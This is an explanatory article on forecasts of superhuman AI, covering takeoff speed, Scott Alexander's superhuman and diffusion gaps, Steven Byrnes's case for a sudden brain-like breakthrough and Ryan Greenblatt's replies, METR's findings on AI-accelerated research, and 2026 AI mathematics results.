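# Sudden breakthroughs and slow adoption in forecasts of superhuman AI

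## How fast AI could improve and how fast it would be used

Superhuman AI, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI, is AI that would be clearly better than the best human experts across nearly all intellectual fields. As of late November 2026, nobody has shown such a system. Forecasts of its arrival and effects range from a few years to many decades, partly because forecasters are answering different questions. Some ask how quickly a discovery about how to build or train AI could produce superhuman ability somewhere, most likely inside the company that made the discovery. Others ask how quickly that ability would enter ordinary work and life, which requires firms to build products on it, staff to learn to use them and regulators to permit them. A laboratory could build a superhuman system within a year of a discovery, while most offices might work much as before for another twenty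 years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three events: a capability exists for the first time, widely used products incorporate it, and it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

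Public statements often blur the distinction between how fast AI improves and how fast it is used. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman says that we are already "in the singularity", the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development. Axios adds that people still choose the research goals and check the results, and that even if AI improved explosively inside the laboratories, daily life could take far longer to change.

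### Models, architectures and paradigms

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values over many examples to improve the model's outputs. The architecture is the design that determines what gets multiplied by what, in which order, and which parts of the input can influence which parts of the output. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model.

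The transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, is the standard example of a new architecture. Many earlier language models read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary, so each step depended on the previous one and information about earlier words was gradually lost. The transformers behind today's chatbots compare each word or word fragment directly with those before it and take in information from each in proportion to its relevance. During training they can do this for every position in a text at once. That suits chips built for parallel calculation, and it let developers train much larger models on much more text.

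Transformers can be trained on different kinds of data and by different methods. A large language model (LLM) first learns to predict text and then usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The "reasoning" models that appeared from 2024 onwards, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, owed more to reinforcement learning than to any new architecture. A paradigm is the whole approach, including architecture, training method and source of data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes the current paradigm as pretraining a large model, training it further, giving it extra computation when it answers and surrounding it with supporting software.

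People often use "architecture" to mean any new method, including a change to training or data that leaves the architecture the same. Someone who says superhuman AI "needs a new architecture" may mean a better transformer or a completely different way of learning. A company that has invested heavily in LLMs could adopt a better transformer much more easily.

AI also improves without any single discovery. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so a tenfold gain means one tenth of the compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending on hardware, and three times the algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They credit the efficiency gains largely to the accumulation of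 many small changes, and less to rare breakthroughs like the transformer. Because this trend is already steep, a sudden discovery would have to be large to stand out. Forecasters call a jump well above the past trend a discontinuity, and often measure it by how many years of earlier progress it delivers at once. At tenfold a year, a method that cut compute needs a hundredfold would equal about two years of progress.

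### AGI, superhuman AI and takeoff

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, but definitions differ in how much they require. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind require about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander requires enough intelligence to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The median human could not do the job of a tax lawyer or a structural engineer, so a system might meet the DeepMind definition well before it met Alexander's.

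The wording of a survey question alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The 69-year difference is strange, since an occupation consists of tasks, and Sarma and colleagues list it among the framing effects that weaken such surveys.

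Definitions of superhuman AI vary even more. Alexander requires AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, but he allows different systems to cover different fields. Genewein and colleagues require one system, possibly made up of millions of copies, that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An AI physicist better than Einstein and a separate AI composer better than Mozart would count towards Alexander's definition but fall well short of Genewein and colleagues'.

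Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superhuman AI. People call it fast if it takes months or a few years and slow if it takes much longer. Accounts of a fast takeoff most often explain it by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed an economic definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. The world economy now grows about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would bring unprecedented economic change.

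Christiano's test measures improvement and use together. If a company went from AGI to superhuman AI in six months, but regulation and slow reorganisation then held back adoption for fifteen years, economic output would climb gradually and would probably double over four years before it doubled in one. That would count as a slow takeoff under the test, even though the AI itself had improved extremely fast in the laboratory. Many disagreements about "takeoff speed" are partly about which measure to use.

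### The dispute since 1965

In a classic 1965 argument, the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design a machine better than itself. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument implies that machines would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how fast. That depends on how long each round of improvement takes and whether each improvement is harder to find than the last.

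Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated how fast AI would improve in a series of blog posts that began in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a small group might find the key insights and that its system could then improve itself past everyone else's in a short time. Hanson expected intelligence to come from a large accumulation of knowledge and tools, made by many organisations that trade with and copy one another, so that growth would speed up across the whole economy and no single project would get far ahead of the others. Christiano's view was closer to Hanson's. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at research, someone will build one that is decent at it, and that one will already be changing the world. Steven Byrnes has since defended a position closer to Yudkowsky's, in which a new approach jumps to superintelligence with little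 warning.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor shifted attention to how AI is used in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades, because a new method must pass through several further stages, each with its own speed limit, before it changes the economy. They grant that methods may improve suddenly, but they reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea. Even so, they say their argument for slow effects would apply even if progress in methods could be sped up arbitrarily. The argument does depend on the premise that AI's benefits and harms come mainly from deployment, so a reader who thinks that a system inside a laboratory could do great good or harm before anyone adopts it has a reason to resist the conclusion.

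### Alexander's two gaps

Alexander gives separate probabilities for how fast AI will improve and how fast it will be used after AGI, which he defines as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His superhuman gap is the time from AGI to AI that surpasses the top geniuses in 90% of fields. His diffusion gap is the time from AGI until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs.

| Alexander's estimate | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
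|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| Superhuman gap is shorter than | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Diffusion gap is shorter than | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |

He leaves the last cell empty because he thinks other changes would by then have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

His case for a short superhuman gap is that AI went from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years in many domains, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. He cites chess and Go. AlphaGo supports his case, since it beat a professional Go player in 2015 and one of the world's best the following spring. Chess is a weaker example, because more than eight years passed between a computer's first tournament win over a grandmaster, in 1988, and Deep Blue's match victory over the world champion. To estimate the diffusion gap, he starts with the personal computer,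 which took about 20 years to reach most jobs after it had become invaluable in them. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster. Nearly all the probability he gives to a diffusion gap of more than ten years comes from regulation.

Taken in sequence, his medians put AGI in 2034, superhuman AI in 2038, and AI doing half of knowledge work in 2044. For the six years between the last two dates, superhuman AI would exist while people still did most knowledge work. Astral Codex Ten concludes more generally that in most timelines, superhuman intelligence arrives before human-range intelligence has finished spreading.

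A rough check supports the word "most". If the two gaps are independent, there is a 37.5% chance that the diffusion gap is above ten years (50%) and the superhuman gap is below ten (75%). A diffusion gap of three to ten years (25%) with a superhuman gap under one year (25%) adds about 6%, so superhuman AI certainly comes first in about 44% of cases. By the same method, diffusion certainly comes first in about 19%. The order in the remaining 37.5% can't be determined from the figures, but splitting those cases evenly puts superhuman AI first about five times in eight. The gaps are probably not independent, though. Rapid self-improvement would shorten both, since very capable AI could help firms to install it, and a shortage of chips would lengthen both. The more closely the gaps move together, the stronger Alexander's conclusion becomes, because his superhuman gap is shorter at both probability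 levels where he gives figures for the two gaps.

These calculations are uncertain because their inputs are one writer's judgements, not estimates from a fitted model. Alexander calls his ten-year median for diffusion naive and says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on timelines. His figures also assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause in AI research, though he puts the chance of a well-designed pause between the United States and China at about 40%.

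He calls recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model, and some evidence on it appeared five months later. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR judged that, at least on easily measured tasks, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

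In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) saw the findings as a strong reason to expect early automation of AI research, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating from there to superintelligence. In Alexander's terms, early automation mainly makes AGI arrive sooner, and the superhuman gap shrinks a great deal only if the acceleration continues.

### The strongest systems in late 2026

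Judging by ordinary office work, neither of Alexander's clocks has started. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra all came out between 9 and 17 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. AI does best where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Genewein and colleagues list achievements by recent systems that include writing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checkable proofs, translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. AI has done less well at everyday work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real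 work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The commentator Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. In the METR study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A common measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that time horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks imply and are growing more slowly, though he has little comparable data from Anthropic.

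## The argument that one discovery could be enough

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are all large language models, and most people who expect superhuman AI soon expect it to come from improving these models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) instead expects it to come from a method that nobody has discovered yet. Byrnes works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, and "foom" is slang in his field for a sudden, explosive rise in ability. He thinks a small group could take a new method from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, using a handful of chips and giving almost no warning. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance hold a different view.

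His argument has six premises: the human brain proves that a general learning method exists; the method is fairly simple; LLMs lack it; training an AI with it would take very little compute; getting from the first impressive results to superhuman AI would take little more research; and that research would take two years at most.

### What the human brain proves

Byrnes describes the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as about 100 million copies of roughly the same small circuit, which start with random connections and learn from experience. One brain design, shared by 8 billion people, can learn carpentry, contract law or algebra. People have also used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, which had no obvious connection to life on the African savannah, so evolution can't have prepared the brain for each of them separately. At least one general learning method therefore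 exists. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of contradictory theories about how the cortex works. A correct and complete theory would let a programmer build a working copy, and nobody has built one, so Byrnes concludes that the method is still undiscovered.

Byrnes infers from the size of the genome that the brain's learning method is fairly simple, and he calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each is about 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the whole body. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genes can't list their strengths and can only encode a procedure for learning them. Evolution also had little time to add new machinery after human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

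He thinks LLMs lack this core. He points out that people can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without help from any other kind of mind, and that no AI can. Developers make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of compute and engineering, and he expects no amount of further training or supporting software to close the gap. He says he won't argue for this belief in the post. This is a large gap in his argument, because if LLMs reach superhuman level first, a later discovery would arrive in a world that superhuman AI had already changed.

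An AI with the core would pick up a new job much as a new employee does. Today engineers have to adapt AI to each new field. Many researchers expect future AI to do that adapting, but Byrnes thinks it would become unnecessary. To run a restaurant, an LLM might need a large collection of restaurateurs' emails or a simulated restaurant to practise in, and sometimes neither exists. A person can learn on the job. In a reply to the post, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, agrees that the two kinds of learning differ but doubts that the difference changes the overall speed much, provided that AI can design its own training quickly and cheaply.

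### Compute, research and time

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used to train LLMs in 2022. His reference point is OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, and to finish a training run in a "couple weeks". One H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so ten would take a little over three weeks at full speed. A single gaming card would take a few years, compared with the many months he guesses, so his numbers are only rough.

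Byrnes's premise is a guess based on his views about what the brain computes, and he defends it elsewhere. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times Byrnes's figure, and priced it at around $200,000 in 2025, which a small company could also afford. Another commenter objected that counting operations is the wrong measure, because the brain excels at passing signals between huge numbers of connections, while chips spend much of their time moving data. That would mean a few chips might not be nearly enough. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew how.

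Byrnes estimates that the last stretch of research before superhuman AI would take 0 to 30 person-years. He starts counting when the new method is clearly relevant to AGI, meaning that many people see it as a path to AGI in the near future or that it does impressive intellectual work beyond what LLMs can do. The estimate excludes the earlier research, which he expects to be long and hard. LLMs already do so much that a rival method would attract little money or attention until it beat them at something. Byrnes therefore places nearly all the difficulty of inventing superhuman AI before the point when outsiders have any reason to notice the method.

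He estimates that this last stretch would take zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both thresholds within the same week. Even at the high end, he expects superhuman AI to exist before its makers have started selling anything. The system wouldn't know everything at first. It might, for example, be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency, but know more than any human expert after a day of reading and experimenting.

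### The AlphaZero analogy

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying any human games. It started with random moves and improved by playing against itself, a form of reinforcement learning. A program that learns by imitation is trained to predict what a human master would do, so the closer it gets to a perfect score, the more it plays like a master. AlphaZero was trained to win, and a winning move counts whether or not any human would have found it, so there is no reason for improvement to stop at human level.

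Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to follow the same course. An LLM becomes useful quickly because it imitates text in which people have already worked things out, but he thinks it then can't go beyond existing human knowledge. A system that learns from scratch would be useless for much longer. But if it came to understand physics as well as a physicist, it would have done so by figuring things out, and more training should take it further. Its developers could also give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies had learned. Byrnes cites Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence that people do more than imitate, because children created this full grammatical language without having learned one from adults. He argues that an LLM that had never seen grammatical text would not invent grammar.

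Go programs improved quickly through the human range, but how quickly depends on the measure. Greenblatt notes that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run, using less than three times the compute. He thinks comparisons within a single run overstate the speed. Allowing for that, he estimates that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman player would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute for AI now grows tenfold a year, and at that rate the increase would take 1.5 to 2.5 years. Greenblatt expects slower progress for general AI, and at the rate he expects, crossing the same range would take about four and a half years.

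Whether anyone would have to wait that long depends on how many chips the new method needed at the start. A group that trained a skilled-human-level system on ten H100s could multiply its compute by 300 by using 3,000 H100s, and many companies already own that many. If the method first worked only in the largest data centres, there would be no spare chips to scale up with, and Greenblatt's slower climb would be more likely. Byrnes's guess about compute therefore matters for how fast progress would be, as well as who could take part.

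Learning is also unusually easy in board games. The rules never change, a computer can simulate them perfectly, and a program can lose a million games without consequence. An AI learning to run a company would get slow and ambiguous feedback, and its mistakes would cost money. AlphaZero is good evidence that a system can pass human level without imitating people, but weaker evidence that it would do so quickly outside games. People do learn from messy feedback, but they take decades. Byrnes replies that faster chips, parallel training and the removal of human inefficiencies would make this learning at least a hundred times faster.

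### Bostrom's formula and why self-improvement may not be needed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people and machines put into improving the AI. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Progress can therefore be fast either because a lot of effort goes in or because each improvement is easy.

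Byrnes contrasts his view with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. He says the same stretch takes millions of person-years of research in that scenario. The table compares his upper figure with one million person-years. In each case, the work starts with 100 researchers, and the effort either stays constant or doubles at regular intervals as AI takes over more of the research.

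| Research effort | 30 person-years of work | 1 million person-years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 100 researchers | 3.6 months | 10,000 years |
| Doubles every year | 3.3 months | 12.8 years |
| Doubles every month | 1.8 months | 16 months |

If a million person-years of work remain, the speed of takeoff depends on how fast the effort grows. *AI 2027* gets its fast takeoff from recursive self-improvement, which raises optimisation power faster than the work gets harder. If only 30 person-years remain, 100 people would finish in under four months without any help from AI. Byrnes thinks self-improvement could still happen, but would only shorten a period that was already short. Yudkowsky put much more weight on self-improvement, but Byrnes reasons that an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would owe that skill to a general ability to figure things out, so the decisive jump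 would already have happened.

Person-years are not fully interchangeable, as the arithmetic requires, because researchers have to wait for the results of one experiment before they can design the next. If a training run takes two weeks, researchers can do about eight in a row in 3.6 months. If a run took six months, eight runs would take four years however many people were available. Byrnes expects researchers to shorten the runs early, since nobody would wait for a year-long run when a few months of engineering could make it much faster.

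Byrnes's conclusion follows if recalcitrance is low. But this argument gives no reason to think it is, and nobody can measure recalcitrance for a method that doesn't exist yet.

### Why nobody has found it yet

Christiano and others have long argued that if a much better way to build AI existed, the people competing for the profits would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies have been rare, but he lists some ideas that people could have had years earlier, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. As a closer comparison, he cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize offered since 2000. The eventual proof might still be short. Researchers were also confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before the computer scientist Judea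 Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

Byrnes's suitcase example gives his argument little support, because few people were trying to improve suitcases, while companies spend many billions on AI. The cortex is a better example. It works, yet decades of well-funded research haven't explained it, so heavy investment evidently doesn't guarantee discovery. But a problem that experts haven't solved in decades may stay unsolved for much longer. Byrnes's argument is a fair answer to the claim that no better method exists, but it doesn't indicate when someone will find one.

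### How many separate ideas the brain may need

A fairly simple method could still consist of many parts. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggested imagining 20 separate innovations behind human intelligence, each hard to discover and each making an AI somewhat smarter. The genome has ample room for them. Evolution works by small steps that normally have to be useful before they can spread, so each innovation should have brought some benefit without the later ones. Researchers who found the first few might build an AI at the level of an unskilled worker, or one that was very expensive to run, and spend years looking for the rest.

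Byrnes accepts that a partial version would work badly, but he says it also wouldn't do anything LLMs can't already do, so it wouldn't yet count as impressive and the 30 person-years wouldn't have started. Another commenter supported him with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. That could well be true of people copying a brain, but it is less likely to be true of people who arrive at similar ideas by experiment, since they would tend to keep the changes that improved results.

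This reply makes the claim harder to test, because the standard for an impressive method rises as LLMs improve. In 2025 a new method could have met that standard by doing research mathematics. By late 2026 it would have to do something considerably harder, so it would already be closer to superhuman AI when people first noticed it. That makes the figure of 30 person-years more believable, but only because it covers a smaller advance.

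Greenblatt objects that simple ideas can take years to work out in practice. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes a modern LLM work, yet those ideas took many years of research to develop, and the brain looks more complicated to him than an LLM. Other commenters doubt that the cortex works on some undiscovered principle. One, who has modelled other parts of the brain, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that LLMs lack something like the brain's deeper regions. If so, AGI might be built by adding to an LLM.

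In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks how new a "new paradigm" would have to be. He arranges AI methods as a family tree that runs from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning and the transformer to today's reasoning models. He expects AGI to share neural networks with LLMs, and probably deep learning too. The later the new method branches off, the more of today's chips, code and expertise its developers could reuse. That could speed up its development, but it would also make a large AI company more likely to get there first by modifying something it already had.

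### Whether imitation would smooth the jump

Even if the new method could learn without imitation, its developers might use imitation anyway. Greenblatt argues that nearly every approach to AI can be combined with it. A company with an early, inefficient version of a brain-like method could train it on the best human text or combine it with an LLM, and so get useful results sooner, from a less capable system. Progress would then come through a series of improving hybrids rather than one leap.

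Byrnes replies that imitation might do harm. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks him what he means. If something in her brain made her repeat his words in similar situations, she would probably learn less. Byrnes agrees that predicting what Bob would say is useful, but he expects a hybrid that still relied on imitation to be no better than an LLM. Greenblatt answers that developers only need to find some way to use human data, and don't have to build a reflex to imitate into the learning process. LLMs trained on miscellaneous computer code get better at many other tasks, and he thinks people learn in a similar way, only from much less data.

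The history of Go programs partly supports both Byrnes and Greenblatt. The original AlphaGo began by imitating human games, improved through self-play, and beat top professionals. AlphaGo Zero later dropped the human games and became stronger still. Imitation produced a useful product earlier, as Greenblatt would expect, but the best system did without it. Byrnes himself compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that, if the comparison holds, LLMs would first automate a large share of human work, and the new method would overtake people a year or two later using vast computing resources. That would be very different from a small team surprising an unprepared world. Greenblatt seems right about this. A company has good reason to sell the hybrid first, and Byrnes's argument holds only if such hybrids fail or nobody builds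 them.

### Which ingredient would slow things down

Several of the advantages on Byrnes's list, such as speed, copying and size, could also help an AI that was still below human level. A fast, cheap system with mediocre judgement might do valuable work years before a human-level one appeared. Byrnes accepts this for any single ingredient but says it can't hold for all of them. He argues that smooth progress would require something that is slow to improve and that allows impressive results while holding back superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of anything that fits. He adds that neuroscientists have published some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, so once researchers understood the outline, they could look up the remaining tricks.

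Greenblatt proposes that algorithmic efficiency would improve slowly. The first working version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and reducing that would take time. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues estimate for current AI, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years. Meanwhile, the inefficient version would already work on a big enough cluster. A thousand times Byrnes's ten chips is 10,000, which the large AI companies have had for years. Greenblatt therefore expects someone with a very large cluster to have automated big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

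Byrnes thinks the efficiency gains would come early, while researchers were still experimenting with small demonstrations and nobody else cared. In a note he added to the post in July 2026, he also rejects the usual comparison with LLMs. He cites his own *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), which attributes LLMs' long run of efficiency gains largely to features that a brain-like AI wouldn't share. His argument then depends heavily on whether a company with a big cluster would try an obscure method at scale before its inventors had made it efficient. AI companies have a strong incentive to look for such methods, but Byrnes could reply that they would have to know which of the many to pick.

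In a second comment, Greenblatt quantified his doubts. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s' worth of compute goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He puts the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extreme superintelligence. He thinks many people in AI safety underrate these larger jumps. He counts the huge investments in LLMs as evidence against Byrnes's picture, because believers in a gradual takeoff predicted them and believers in a sudden one didn't. But he gives this evidence a weight of only two to one, which would lower someone's probability for Byrnes's picture from one half to one third.

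Greenblatt estimates that takeoff will last six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. Byrnes's estimate of zero to two years overlaps with much of that range. They disagree more about the size of the group, the amount of compute and the warning beforehand than about how long takeoff will last. Greenblatt's view doesn't depend on LLMs reaching superintelligence either, since he gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligence will come essentially from scaling them up if AGI arrives before 2035.

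### The ceiling on LLMs and the mathematics of 2026

Byrnes (2026) took up the ceiling again in July, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. He argues that reinforcement learning, though very useful, explains only a small part of what LLMs can do. He measures each stage of training by how many times it doubles the probability of solving a task, counting each doubling as one bit. In his made-up example, imitation raises the chance from practically nothing to 0.1%, a gain of 322 bits, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, a gain of about 10 bits. He also cites research in which models without reinforcement learning, given around a thousand attempts, solved much the same problems as models with it. He warns that those experiments used older, openly available models, and notes that Liu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite.

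The amount of information is a poor guide to importance, as a commenter on the July post pointed out. A few hundred lines of code can describe a whole learning procedure, while a fact about a local pastry shop hardly matters. Ten bits that raise a model's success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten could decide whether it can do research. Byrnes largely agrees, and his claim is about where the abilities come from. He thinks LLMs do best where they have both human examples to imitate and answers that a computer can check. He considers it an open question whether checkable answers alone could take them far beyond human ideas.

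Mathematics has both, and in 2026 LLM systems produced new results there. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points on a flat surface. An AI proof overturned the conjecture that had stood since then, and nine mathematicians checked the proof. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the essayist vzocca accepts the result but sees it as the lucky product of a process with no grasp of truth. He or she acknowledges that several of the experts who verified it took a more generous view. Either way, no human knew the answer before, so LLMs have gone beyond "existing human knowledge" if that means the theorems people have already proved.

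OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is more famous but has been checked less completely. The question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed growing without limit. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had constructed such a breakdown. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once for some 88 hours, and OpenAI released both a written proof and a version in the language Lean. Software can check each logical step of a Lean proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*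 (2026) reported that by 22 September mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct.

People also had a larger part in it than the headlines suggested. Metz (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems* that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between the teams of agents. Human mathematicians were already close to a solution, and the Fields medallist Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next of the seven problems to be solved. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that there were rumours among mathematicians about where the proof came from. OpenAI denies all the allegations. The Erdős result is a clearer test of the ceiling because it was independently checked. LLMs also produced an answer on the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, but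 Byrnes understands that the developers didn't release the model's reasoning, which makes it hard to tell how original the method was.

Discussing the Erdős and Jacobian results under his July post, Byrnes said that his ceiling concerns something bigger than individual theorems. Over about 200 years, mathematicians built number theory up from almost nothing to the Langlands programme, a vast web of links between areas of mathematics. AlphaZero did something comparable for board games when it surpassed centuries of chess and Go knowledge in 72-hour training runs. LLMs, he said, absorb the structure people have built and then adjust it slightly. As evidence, he noted that mathematicians can quickly understand an LLM's result if they already have the right background.

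The later Navier–Stokes proof fits that last point badly. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of its 166 pages. That might mean the proof contains unfamiliar ideas, or only that it is badly written. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University leaned towards the second explanation, since he thought the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". If mathematicians find a new method in it that opens up other problems, that will count against Byrnes's version of the ceiling too. A proof that recombines known techniques would be consistent with it. Byrnes says he finds it hard to turn the limit into concrete predictions. His firmest is that LLMs will never invent science and technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy, which still allows for a great deal of superhuman work.

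The same results are relevant to another objection to his argument, that LLMs will themselves discover the new method. Byrnes's first answer, in *Foom & Doom 1*, was that he expected LLMs to remain research aids, comparable to programming tools or a search engine. A system that solves an open problem in four days with limited human help is already hard to describe that way. His second answer is stronger. He says it wouldn't matter much who made the discovery, because the dangerous period begins afterwards. But who makes it could affect how that period goes. If LLM agents find the new method, they will most likely do so inside a company that can run thousands of them at once and also has the chips to train a large, inefficient version straight away.

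## How much past changes in AI design have been worth

Byrnes expects a single discovery to leave today's methods far behind. Language models have already had one large change of architecture, when the transformer replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. Researchers have tried to estimate how much compute that change saved, how it compares with all the smaller improvements, and how quickly the savings arrived.

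### Putting a number on a better method

Researchers measure the value of a single change of method by its effect on algorithmic efficiency. If the old method takes 300 units of compute to reach a given level of performance and the new one takes 100, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Performance is often measured by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word fragment in text it wasn't trained on.

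In an ablation, researchers replace one component of a modern model with its older version, retrain the model from scratch and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used ablations to investigate a widely cited estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024). Ho's group had compared hundreds of published language models and concluded that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

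Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced components of a tiny transformer with 3.6 million adjustable values, and none gave a twofold gain. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's values during training, gave a 1.67-fold gain over an older one. Moving the step that rescales numbers inside each layer gave a 1.87-fold gain, and a newer way of recording word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Changing the schedule for slowing down learning changed the result by less than 5%.

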